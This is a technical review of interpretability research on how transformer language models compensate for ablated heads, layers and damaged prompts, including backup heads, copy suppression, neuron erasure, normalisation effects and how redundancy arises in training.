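Garcia's swap test exchanged pairs of layers to find those whose exchange changed the predictions least. The other method used centred kernel alignment to find layers with similar internal states. For the least harmful layer by the swap test, perplexity rose by 2.5%, a small increase in loss of about 0.025 nats per token. The increase was almost four times as large for the least harmful layer by centred kernel alignment.

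Garcia also tested whether one layer could replace another by copying its weights into the other's place, so that the model ran one layer twice and skipped the other. In GPT-2 Medium, on 100 prompts, this barely changed the predictions for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, with a KL divergence below 0.10. For the first two layers, the divergence was 2.60. The result for the last two layers is unclear, because the count of 22 implies a divergence below 0.10, but Garcia also writes that every pair involving the last layer exceeded 2.0.

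Here too, some prompts were much more fragile than average. For layers 4 and 5, the most similar pair, the mean divergence was 0.036, but divergence on the worst prompt reached 0.25.

The copying and swapping tests can give different results about which layers a model needs. In every model Garcia tested, swapping two layers changed the predictions no more than copying did, as expected, because both layers still run. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers chosen with the swap test did several times less damage than removing those chosen with the copying test. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the two tests worked about equally well. A layer can therefore be moved with little effect even if its neighbour can't replace it, and neither test directly measures the effect of removing it.

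### Damaging the prompt instead of the model

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the input and left the network unchanged. They tested five instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on science, common-sense and reading-comprehension questions. They deleted words from the questions, replaced words with function words such as "the", shuffled letters within words, or inserted irrelevant sentences. For example, a question about warming one's hands began "George wnats to wram his hndas quickly". They kept the instructions and answer options intact, so the correct answer did not change.

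Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting and replacing words lowered it the most, misspelling them lowered it less, and adding irrelevant sentences lowered it the least. Accuracy fell more on reading comprehension than on the multiple-choice tasks.

Garg and Beck count a prompt as repaired if the model still answers correctly, so some of these repairs may have little to do with the damaged text. The hand-warming question asks which surface produces the most heat when rubbed, and the options are dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil and palms covered with lotion. A model might pick "dry palms" from the options alone, and random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Models are less able to answer this way in reading comprehension because they have to copy the answer from a damaged passage, which may be why that task was the most fragile. Garg and Beck acknowledge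 that knowledge from pretraining may contribute.

#### A small model of number sequences

To exclude such knowledge, Garg and Beck trained small transformers on arithmetic sequences such as "46, 47, 49, 52", where the step grows by one each time. Their main model has ten layers with eight heads each, four million parameters and no MLP layers. They trained it only on undamaged sequences, and it predicted 99.9% of undamaged test sequences correctly. Its accuracy fell to 94.9% when they replaced 10% of the numbers with zeros, 67.0% when they replaced 30% and 22.6% when they replaced 50%.

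The model may get many of these right without repairing anything. Garg and Beck never replaced the last number, and at a damage rate of 30% the second-to-last number survives about 70% of the time. Those two numbers determine the next one in a sequence with a constant step, so a model that read only them would be right on about 70% of such sequences. The model they tested must sometimes use more than that, because other sequences alternate between adding and subtracting, and two numbers are not enough to continue them. But we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model repaired damaged information or relied on what the damage missed.

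Fine-tuning on sequences with half of the numbers replaced made the model much more robust to damage. It could then lose about 90% of the numbers before its accuracy fell to 50%, compared with about 40% for the original model. Its accuracy on undamaged sequences was still 99.7%.

#### Where the damage matters at each layer

Garg and Beck used activation patching to trace the effect of the damage through the network. They ran a damaged prompt and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the damaged positions with those from the clean prompt. They then did the same at the undamaged positions and measured how much each patch changed the correct answer's logit per position.

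In the first layer of the ten-layer model, patching a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions had the larger effect. In the late layers, almost the whole effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The shift from damaged to undamaged positions remained when the final position was excluded. The same shift occurred in the pretrained models, at a depth that depended on the task. In those models, only replaced and misspelled words could be tested, because patching requires prompts with matching token positions.

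Garg and Beck interpret this as repair that starts where the damage is and later collects at the output. A simpler reading is that the damage spreads. At the start, the two runs differ only at the damaged positions, so patching anywhere else does nothing. Attention then carries information from those positions to others, and by the end only the final position can affect the prediction. We should therefore expect a similar shift on prompts the model gets wrong. Their score also uses the absolute change in the logit, so it doesn't distinguish patches that help the answer from those that hurt it.

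Another measurement casts some doubt on the name "restoration". Garg and Beck compared the internal state at the final position in the clean and damaged runs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity stayed at about 0.95 through the layers for sequences that the small model got right, but fell to about 0.40 by the last layer for those it got wrong. If the network restored the state at that position, the similarity should drop and then recover, but on average the successful runs seem never to have moved far from the clean run.

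#### Disabling heads while the prompt is damaged

Garg and Beck also tested whether the small model depends on particular heads to handle the zeros. They disabled four, six or all eight heads in each of the ten layers, one layer at a time. The table shows accuracy averaged over the layers.

| Numbers replaced | No heads disabled | Four heads | Six heads | All eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
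| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Disabling every head in a layer barely changed the average. Garg and Beck conclude that repair relies on information accumulated in the residual stream rather than on any single specialised head.

However, they disabled each head by making it attend equally to the current position and every earlier one, so it still wrote the average of all the numbers so far to the residual stream. This may change little for a head that normally attends broadly. The intervention shows that the model can work without one layer's selective attention, but the layer may still have supplied useful information. Zero or mean ablation would be a stricter test.

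The average over ten layers could also hide a large drop in one layer. With 30% of the numbers replaced, disabling all eight heads lowered average accuracy from 67.0% to 65.0%. A 20-point drop in one layer and no change in the other nine would produce the same result. The published standard deviations match the spread of individual right and wrong answers, so they don't measure differences between layers.

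The test also does not separate the role of the residual stream from that of the heads. This model has no MLP layers, so everything in its residual stream apart from the embeddings comes from attention heads. Nine layers were left intact, and heads in those layers could well have performed the same function or compensated for the loss. Checking this would require disabling heads in several layers together, as researchers did with the name movers and their backups. Garg and Beck ran the test only on their small models trained for the task, so it is weak evidence about how a pretrained language model handles a damaged prompt.

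#### Predicting which prompts will fail

In the pretrained models, a simple classifier could partly predict failure from the first layer's state at the final position of the damaged prompt. It gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 75% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. When Garg and Beck flagged the riskiest 10% of prompts, they caught 16% to 33% of the failures. Some of the classifier's accuracy may only reflect how badly they had damaged each prompt, because these results combine light and heavy damage. They control for severity in other analyses for this reason.

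They also argue that prompts fail when the damage pushes the network into a region where it responds less linearly. They moved the state at the final position part of the way, a fraction $\alpha$, from its clean value towards its damaged value. They then compared the actual change in the answer's logit with a straight-line prediction from the gradient. If $e$ is the full displacement and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the error of that prediction is approximately

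$$r(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\left|e^\top H e\right|$$

The error for failed prompts was about twice the error for repaired ones at $\alpha = 0.25$ and about four times at $\alpha = 1$. This shows that failed prompts respond less linearly, but the cause could simply be that the damage moved them further. Garg and Beck reject that explanation because they think the growth in the ratio points to stronger curvature. But in their formula, $\alpha^2$ cancels in the ratio of the two errors, so curvature alone would keep the ratio constant. The growth must come from higher-order terms, and a larger displacement would make those matter more too.

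### Why the recovery rates do not share a scale

The figures 70%, 72% to 95% and 94.9% are percentages of different things, so they are not comparable estimates of how well transformers recover.

| Study | What changed | Score | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | One attention layer's output at the final token | Logit of the intact model's top token | About 70% of the lost direct effect restored, for middle layers |
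| Rushing and Nanda | One attention head's output | Logit of the correct next token | Partial repair on average, with no reliable percentage |
| Lad and colleagues | One whole layer, or the order of two | Agreement with the intact model's top token | 72% to 95% |
| Garg and Beck | Numbers in the prompt of a small model | Correct final answer | 94.9% with a tenth replaced, 22.6% with half replaced |

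The same percentage of logit recovery can preserve every top prediction on one set of prompts and none on another, because the result also depends on the answer's original lead over its closest competitor. Suppose an ablation removes a direct effect of 2.0 and later layers restore 1.4, or 70%. The answer's logit falls by 0.6. If the competitor's logit does not change, the answer stays the top token when its original lead was 4.0, but not when it was 0.5.

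High agreement does not require restoration. The hypothetical 24-layer model keeps its prediction after losing a layer, even though nothing compensates for the loss. Its recovery would be 100% by Lad and colleagues' score and 0% by McGrath and colleagues' score.

The choice of text also affects how much recovery a study measures. McGrath and colleagues used facts that the model could already complete, and Rushing and Nanda focused on tokens where the ablated head contributed most. Lad and colleagues included every kind of token in ordinary text. Many of these tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word, and a model can lose a lot of confidence on them before its top prediction changes.

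It is hard to define what is lost when a prompt is damaged. Removing a head takes away a known contribution, so researchers can measure how much later components compensate for it. But replacing a number in a prompt may take away nothing the model would have used. To compare the two kinds of damage, researchers would need to measure how much the damaged words or numbers contributed to the answer on the clean prompt, and whether other parts of the prompt contributed more after the damage.

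## Which components compensate for a removed head

When removing a head costs less than its direct effect, something later in the model must have changed its contribution to the answer. A component that normally works against the answer may do so less, or another may begin to support it. The final normalisation may also enlarge what is left. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these effects separately on the indirect object task in GPT-2 XL. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name, starting with the most important, and divided the repair into three parts:

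$$D - H = R + B + N$$

$D$ is the removed heads' direct contribution to the logit difference, and $H is how far the logit difference fell after their removal. $R$ is the change in the contribution of the copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the correct name's logit. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. With ten heads removed, the repair ($D - H$) was 0.97 logits. The copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

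$B$ combines the effects of heads that take over the removed head's function and MLP neurons that stop erasing its output, so distinguishing the two requires other experiments.

### Copy suppression

A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a token that earlier components already predict and that has appeared before in the text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues worked out the mechanism for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and":

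1. Earlier components copy "love" from the text and predict it as the next token.
2. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love".
3. It writes against "love", which lowers that token's logit and makes "war" more likely.

The weights support the last two steps. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token would make it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. To test the attention, McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query, which imitates a residual stream that predicts that token. In 95.7% of cases, the head's attention score was highest for that same token. The match was much weaker when they instead used the token's embedding, as processed by the first MLP layer. The head therefore seems to attend to tokens the model is predicting, not just to repeats of the current token.

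They then tested how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary web text this mechanism explains. They kept only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly, and only the part of the output that lowers those tokens' own logits. Everything else they replaced with averages or deleted. The share of the effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

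where each $D$ is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9%. It depends on the measure, since the same test gives 45% for the absolute change in loss. The two restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a high percentage doesn't by itself identify a copy-suppression head.

On the indirect object task, the negative heads should have less to suppress once the name movers no longer predict "Mary". To check this, McDougall and colleagues replaced only what the negative heads receive from the name movers, using activations from prompts with three unrelated names. This almost eliminated the extra attention the negative heads gave to "Mary" over the first "John", leaving a difference of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

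They also calculated how much of the repair these two heads provide. If a later component $c$ contributes $x_c$ to the logit difference before the name movers are gone and $y_c$ afterwards, its share is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the net change. This result comes from one task and one model, whose negative heads are among the strongest the researchers found. The paper's text describes an ablation of all three name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9.

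Less suppression of "Mary" may not explain the whole 39%. It can raise a negative head's contribution at most to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 increased the logit difference after their ablation. This is possibly because the head then suppresses "John" more than "Mary", which would also favour the right answer.

Negative heads attend more to a name that the name movers copy, whereas backups attend less to it, so removing the name movers changes both groups in ways that raise the logit of "Mary". Negative heads can also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 suppresses a token less when 10.7 has already lowered its logit, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the token more. This preserves the suppression, so compensation does not always raise the logit of the token that earlier heads predicted.

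Larger models seem to get less repair from this route. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy-suppression heads in Llama 2 7B and 13B, and on the indirect object task they saw no clear division between positive and negative heads there. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data. Removing the same number of heads does different amounts of damage in different models, so they estimated the repair at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. These are the results for the smallest and largest models:

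| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Share of the 0.5-logit loss offset by weaker suppression | 73% | About 10% |
| Total repair by all routes | 0.55 logits | 0.12 logits |

The smallest model performed slightly better than before the ablation, while about three quarters of the loss remained in the largest. The 39% from GPT-2 small is therefore a poor guide to a model a hundred times its size.

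### Erasure by MLP neurons

MLP layers can also cancel what earlier heads write. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds $x$ to the answer's logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the head also stops this subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, an effect called anti-erasure.

The neuron can compensate only if it responds to the head. If an earlier component drives both, removing the head leaves the neuron's $-0.7x$ in place, and the logit falls by the full $x$.

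McGrath and colleagues had found erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They started with head 10.11 in Pythia 160M, which comes just before the final MLP layer. They resample-ablated the head, selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired most, and found the neuron that repaired most on each token. Most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually supported the correct token, so measuring only its total contribution would have hidden the erasure.

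They repeated the test with one late head in each of four models, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama 7B, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 on more than 40% of these tokens. If the layer's 11,008 neurons had shared the repair equally, each would have done about 0.01% of it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. As a hypothetical example, if five neurons each added 0.1 to the answer's logit while 500 others each subtracted 0.001, the top five would seem to repair 0.5 logits, but the layer as a whole would repair nothing. In Llama 7B, only the top-ranked neuron was typically an erasing neuron, so the other high-ranking neurons must have helped in some other way.

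The neurons involved also change between prompts. For head 10.11, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each of the selected tokens. No neuron made the top ten on more than 16% of those tokens. Their impression was that the same neurons often recur within one prompt, which would fit neurons that each suppress a particular group of related words. There is thus no fixed set of anti-erasure neurons that a researcher could add to a circuit, as they could with the backup name movers.

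Ahmad and colleagues used model weights to look for such neurons. In four models judging whether statements were true or false, they first found one or two neurons that accounted for about half of the verdict. They then examined later neurons, and some other directions in the weights, that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably to changes in the main neurons' signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Directions whose input weights more closely matched the main neuron's output weights tended to respond more strongly (rank correlation 0.73).

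This suggests that the connections used for the repair already exist in the intact model. But the same match predicted how much a direction contributes in the intact model about equally well, so it may indicate general importance rather than compensation specifically. The proportion, 52 out of 68, also depends on how Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions.

### The final normalisation

Even a last-layer head can appear to be repaired, because the scale $S$ by which the model divides the final residual stream is proportional to that vector's length. If an ablation reduces the scale to $S'$, everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the correct token's logit for a head with nothing after it but the normalisation:

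$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_h$$

If the logit is 20, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the first term is $0.02 \times 20 = 0.40$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by 0.11, so normalisation offsets 0.39 of the 0.5 lost. With a ratio above about 1.026, the logit would rise.

Normalisation can restore much of the answer's logit but little of its lead, because it enlarges the competitors' logits too. Suppose removing a head lowers the answer's logit from 20 to 19.5 and leaves the strongest competitor's at 18. If normalisation then scales both up by 2%, the answer rises to 19.89 and the competitor to 18.36. The answer's lead, which was 2 before the head was removed, is now 1.53. Normalisation has repaired 78% of the loss in the answer's logit but only 6% of the loss in its lead.

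The scale usually shrinks because a useful head tends to write in a similar direction to the rest of the model. The final vector is $a + b$, where $a$ is the head's output and $b$ is everything else. Deleting $a$ shortens the vector unless $b$ has a large enough component in the opposite direction to $a$ ($2\,a \cdot b < -\lVert a \rVert^2$). Mean and resample ablation replace $a$ with another vector, which can restore some of the length.

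Rushing and Nanda saw this pattern in head 11.2 of Pythia 160M. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the normalisation scale shrank 100% of the time with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against zero ablation and suggest freezing the normalisation or using path patching.

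To estimate how much normalisation matters in general, they subtracted the changes in all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to normalisation. On average, it made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. They present this as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise figure. Because it is another average of capped percentages, they point out that it could also mean normalisation more than makes up for the direct effect on 30% of tokens and does little on the rest. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60% of a direct effect, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair on the first reading and 30% of it on the second.

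Normalisation accounts for less of the compensation in later studies. Gupta and colleagues found that it never contributed more than 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL, however many heads they removed, and that its contribution turned slightly negative beyond about 140 heads. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Both groups measured the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. This probably explains much of the gap with earlier studies, because rescaling changes a difference of 4 much less than it changes a logit of 20.

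When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the AUC of their search for backup name movers rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 81% of their growth in importance, while the other heads' average growth fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had therefore been adding noise to the ranking, and it does not cause most of the backups' response.

### Later heads that read an unfinished task

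Rushing and Nanda connect the backup heads to the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many components refine a prediction as it builds up in the residual stream, instead of each doing one fixed step of a long procedure. Under this hypothesis, the name movers and their backups would be able to perform the same function, and the earlier heads would signal to the later ones that it has been done.

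Their main new evidence is a test of whether heads respond to their own output. They recorded what a head wrote, added it to the residual stream that the head reads, and ran the head again. If the output contains a signal that the task is finished, the head should do less on the second run. The direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium fell when they added three times its output, and the reduction grew with the amount added. They call heads that behave this way self-repressing.

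This fits the hypothesis, but normalisation could also explain it more simply. The model normalises the residual stream before a head reads it, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else in the head's input, including the signal that a task is pending. Adding a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction would be a useful control. Rushing and Nanda also found heads whose direct effect grew when they read their own output, and others that showed a mixture of growth and self-repression, so self-repression is not a general property of heads.

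As counter-evidence, they report anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired. They suggest that a model needs these basic operations on every prompt and has heads dedicated to them. Other tasks may be too complex for several heads to perform interchangeably, and they cite the S-inhibition heads of the indirect object circuit as an example.

Of these cases, the induction heads are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, because they contribute directly to the next-token prediction. Previous-token heads act mostly through other heads, so a measure based on direct effects could easily miss compensation for their removal.

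The Pythia results raise another doubt about whether spare heads routinely take over unfinished tasks. If they did, one might expect more compensation in larger models, which generally have more heads. In the 410-million-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues found that other attention heads offset about 80% of the loss remaining after the change in suppression. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, the figure was only about a tenth. However, these are net figures, and heads that start to help can be offset by others that do worse. Gupta and colleagues also prevented selected heads from responding, and report that those heads' responses protected the answer at every model size.

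### Transfer of function or by-product

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models learn self-repair in training. They became more cautious after finding that normalisation repairs a logit through arithmetic alone. Ablation can also produce internal states that no real prompt would, and training doesn't prepare a model for them. McGrath and colleagues were puzzled for a similar reason, since models are never ablated in normal use and parameters that protect against ablation therefore seem wasted.

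Calling the response a "by-product" could mean that it is an artefact of an abnormal internal state, or that it is the ordinary behaviour of components that exist for other reasons. For the backup name movers, the evidence is against an artefact but compatible with ordinary behaviour.

Gong and colleagues removed matched sets of other heads, but this did not reveal the backups. If abnormal states caused the backups' response, any equally severe ablation should have produced it.

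When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the harm from ablating a backup rose at every step, from 0.047 logits to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Ablating a random head had almost no effect throughout. If backups responded only to an abnormal state, the milder reductions should have had little effect. Ahmad and colleagues kept closer to natural conditions by moving a neuron's activation between the values it takes on a true statement and its false counterpart. They fitted a straight line to each later direction's response at three settings. At two held-back intermediate settings, the typical error was 9% of the direction's full range. Other smooth curves might fit as well, but the result rules out a response that appears only under an extreme intervention.

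These tests do not show whether a component takes over a function or merely stops opposing it. Freezing a component's response does not show this either, because forcing a negative head to keep suppressing "Mary" also hurts the model. The component's contribution once the original signal is gone is more informative. This is the term $\text{own}_r$ in the formula by Ahmad and colleagues, $E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$. It is zero for the neuron that subtracts $0.7x$, since that neuron adds no information of its own about the answer. For the eight backup name movers, the direct contribution after the ablation was 1.68 logits in favour of "Mary". The removed heads cannot have supplied that information, so the backups must be getting the name from the prompt by another route. They have therefore taken over the function, whatever the reason they are able to do so.

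This comparison works only if the intervention removes the signal without reversing it. As Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in Gemma 2 9B and then pushed it towards the wrong verdict, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9. A component that always opposes the signal will support the right answer once the signal favours the wrong one, so the change of sign is not evidence that the neuron had become a backup.

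The share of repair that comes from transfer varies between models. In Pythia 410M, weaker suppression supplied about two thirds of the repair at a loss of 0.5 logits, leaving at most a third of the net repair for all other heads, MLP layers and normalisation combined. In GPT-2 XL, with ten heads removed, weaker suppression supplied only a third. The 0.51 logits from other components cannot all be counted as transfer, because they include both heads that begin to supply the name and neurons that stop erasing it, and Gupta and colleagues did not separate the two.

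## Evidence from training on why spare heads exist

A language model never loses heads in normal use, so training shouldn't reward it for keeping spares. Either the model does lose heads in some form during training, or the spare heads exist for another reason.

### Dropout and natural dropout

Wang and colleagues suggested that spare heads come from training with dropout, which OpenAI used for GPT-2. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero while the model learns to predict the next word, so the model should learn not to depend on any single part.

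McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a model that DeepMind had trained without dropout or related methods that skip whole layers. They write that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout could still have helped produce the backups in GPT-2 small. We can't estimate its contribution by comparing the two models, because they also differ in size and training data, and the researchers removed whole attention layers from DeepMind's model but three heads from GPT-2 small. Dropout usually removes scattered values, so it is also unclear how well it would prepare a model for losing three complete heads.

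McGrath and colleagues offer a conjecture they call natural dropout. If training updates occasionally break a component, a model with a substitute loses less performance when that happens, even though the finished model never needs the substitute. They stress that nobody has tested this. They also mention an alternative explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but do not say how it would produce repair.

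Redundancy can also arise without damage. Wang and colleagues note that training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts, but that parts are more likely to look redundant when researchers study only one task. Two heads might both copy "Mary" in the indirect object task but do different things on other text. This fits Rushing and Nanda's observation that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text.

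### Many heads that learn one function

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied redundancy in a model small enough to retrain many times. The model has two attention layers, with eight heads in the second, and no MLP layers. They trained it without dropout on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the correct answer is the label that followed the first A. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model has to read the answer from the sequence.

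At first the model learned only to pick one of the two labels it had seen, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as the model formed induction heads, which find an earlier match and copy what came after it. All eight heads in the second layer came to attend more to the right label than the wrong one, and Head 3 did so first and most strongly.

Singh and colleagues then removed one head at a time. Removing head 3 lowered accuracy by about 1% (elsewhere they report a remaining accuracy of around 98%, a loss closer to 2%), and removing any other head had almost no effect. Taken alone, these results would suggest that seven of the eight heads do nothing useful.

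They therefore also ran the opposite test, which measures what one head can do by itself. They switched off every other head in the second layer and left the first layer intact, so that the remaining head still received its usual input. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, and other heads also did well on their own. A head's accuracy in this test tracked how strongly it attended to the right label. The effect of removing a head, which measures what the others cannot replace, did not track this attention.

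This test is harder to apply to a deep model, because switching off all the other heads would also remove the earlier heads that the remaining head depends on. Researchers would have to switch off only the heads they suspect of sharing its function.

Singh and colleagues call the heads additive. Their accuracies clearly don't add up, since head 3 alone and the other seven together each reach about 98%, but their contributions to the logits could. With invented numbers, suppose head 3 adds 4 to the right label's lead over the wrong one and the other seven heads together add another 4. With only two labels to choose between, the probability of the right one is

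$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} = 98.2\% \quad\text{with either group}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-8}} = 99.97\% \quad\text{with both}$$

Removing head 3 would then halve the lead but cost less than two percentage points.

This can happen without any head responding to the loss of another. In this model no head can respond, because all eight are in the same layer. The model therefore shows redundancy but not self-repair, apart from any effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, most of the backup heads do respond. The results of Singh and colleagues can help explain why a model learns several heads with the same function, but not why some of them contribute less while the others are working.

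#### Why the model learns more heads than it needs

To test whether the model needs several heads to learn the task, Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same starting weights once for each of the eight second-layer heads, with only that head active in the layer throughout. The model learned the task almost perfectly with any one of the heads, but the sudden improvement came later than in the full model. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but are not necessary for the final result.

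Spare heads may therefore develop for a reason unrelated to damage. Several heads can reduce the prediction error while it is still large, and they may remain after the model has learned the task. The experiment supports the first part of this explanation, because changing the number of active heads changed the speed of learning, but it doesn't test why the heads remain.

The heads also seem to influence one another's learning. Head 3 learned fastest on its own and became the strongest head in the full model. Head 1 became the second strongest, yet on its own it was the third slowest to learn.

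The first layer also has redundant heads. Three of its heads attend to the previous token, and each alone is enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance. These results come from a tiny model trained on one artificial task, so a large model that has to divide its heads among many tasks may have fewer duplicates.

### Functions that move between heads

In a large model, a head can acquire a function and later lose it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracks this in the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits at each checkpoint in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and scored the heads in those circuits for functions such as moving names.

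In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the model's main successor head (which maps an item in a series to the next one), lost that function towards the end of training, as head 11.0 became better at it. Performance on the tasks stayed stable.

The models' overall method for the indirect object task also stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues used path patching at each checkpoint they examined to measure how much of the effect on the answer came from the expected kinds of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads together, and they did not shift much when individual heads changed function. The method is not identical to GPT-2 small's, since the copy-suppression heads in the Pythia models helped by lowering the wrong name's score.

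Natural dropout requires that components sometimes fail during training, and head 4.6 may be an example. But the order of events is unclear. A bad update might have broken the head, and other heads then took over moving names. Or other heads might have learned to move names first, leaving little pressure to preserve that function in head 4.6, in which case the model never suffered a failure. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair plausibly contributes to the stable performance, but they did not test it.

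One could test this by removing head 4.6 at the last checkpoint where it still moves names. If the heads that later took over contribute more immediately after the removal, the model already had backups. If they do not, training must have built the replacement afterwards by changing weights, which is a different process from self-repair in a finished model.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, come closer to such a test because they disabled heads at successive checkpoints. They studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, they found two heads in layer 3 that attend from "lamb" to the word before it. Disabling head 1 did more harm early in training, and disabling head 2 did more harm later. They call this "passing the baton". This result shows that the model's dependence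 on the heads changed, not just their attention patterns, but it doesn't show whether head 2 took over because head 1 failed.

### Model size and redundancy

Rivière and Trott also compared this model with one that has 410 million parameters. They measured how well the distance between a word's internal vectors in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the smaller model and 52% for the larger one.

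Disabling the selected heads reduced this share by about 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.001 in the larger one, compared with disabling control heads in the same layers. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's heads overlap more in function, since it has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smaller model.

Much of this difference could come from the number of heads, even if no head could replace another. If every head contributed equally, removing one of 24 heads would do 16 times as much harm as removing one of 384. The observed effects differ by a factor of 30, about twice that. The comparison also appears to use the smaller model's best layer but an average over the larger model's layers. At the larger model's best layer, which is its last, the selected heads mattered no more than the controls.

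The change across layers is better evidence of compensation. In the larger model, disabling the heads did the most harm in the first twelve layers, and in the final layers the harm was indistinguishable from that of the controls. Later layers may have recovered the missing information by another route. Checking this would require finding the later heads responsible and preventing them from responding.

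The intervention was also fairly mild. Rivière and Trott disabled a head by setting its query and key weights to zero, or by resetting them to their values at the first training step. The head's attention then no longer depends on comparing words, but the head still writes a mixture of what it reads.

Tigges and colleagues found that larger models have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in a circuit was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. These correlations are based on only a handful of models, and the extra components need not be spares, because the same work may be spread across more heads in larger models.

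Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models repaired less of the loss on the indirect object task. This is compatible with greater redundancy in larger models, because if many heads already contribute a little, removing one does little harm even when the others do not respond.

### Heads that appear in post-training

Most current models go through further training after learning to predict text. Park and colleagues compared circuits for mathematics problems before and after this further training, mainly in Qwen models. They call a head emergent if it appears in the circuit only after the further training.

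Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions added many heads to its circuit, and most of them stayed to the end. About half of them had appeared by the first checkpoint, after 100 steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, added fewer heads, and many of them dropped out again as the reward rose and fell. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, mostly added heads rather than replacing them, and about two thirds of the original heads remained in the circuit.

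Park and colleagues then set five to ten heads at a time to zero in two distilled models. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved from two years of the AIME and from the AMC, both mathematics competitions.

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
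| Emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the original circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
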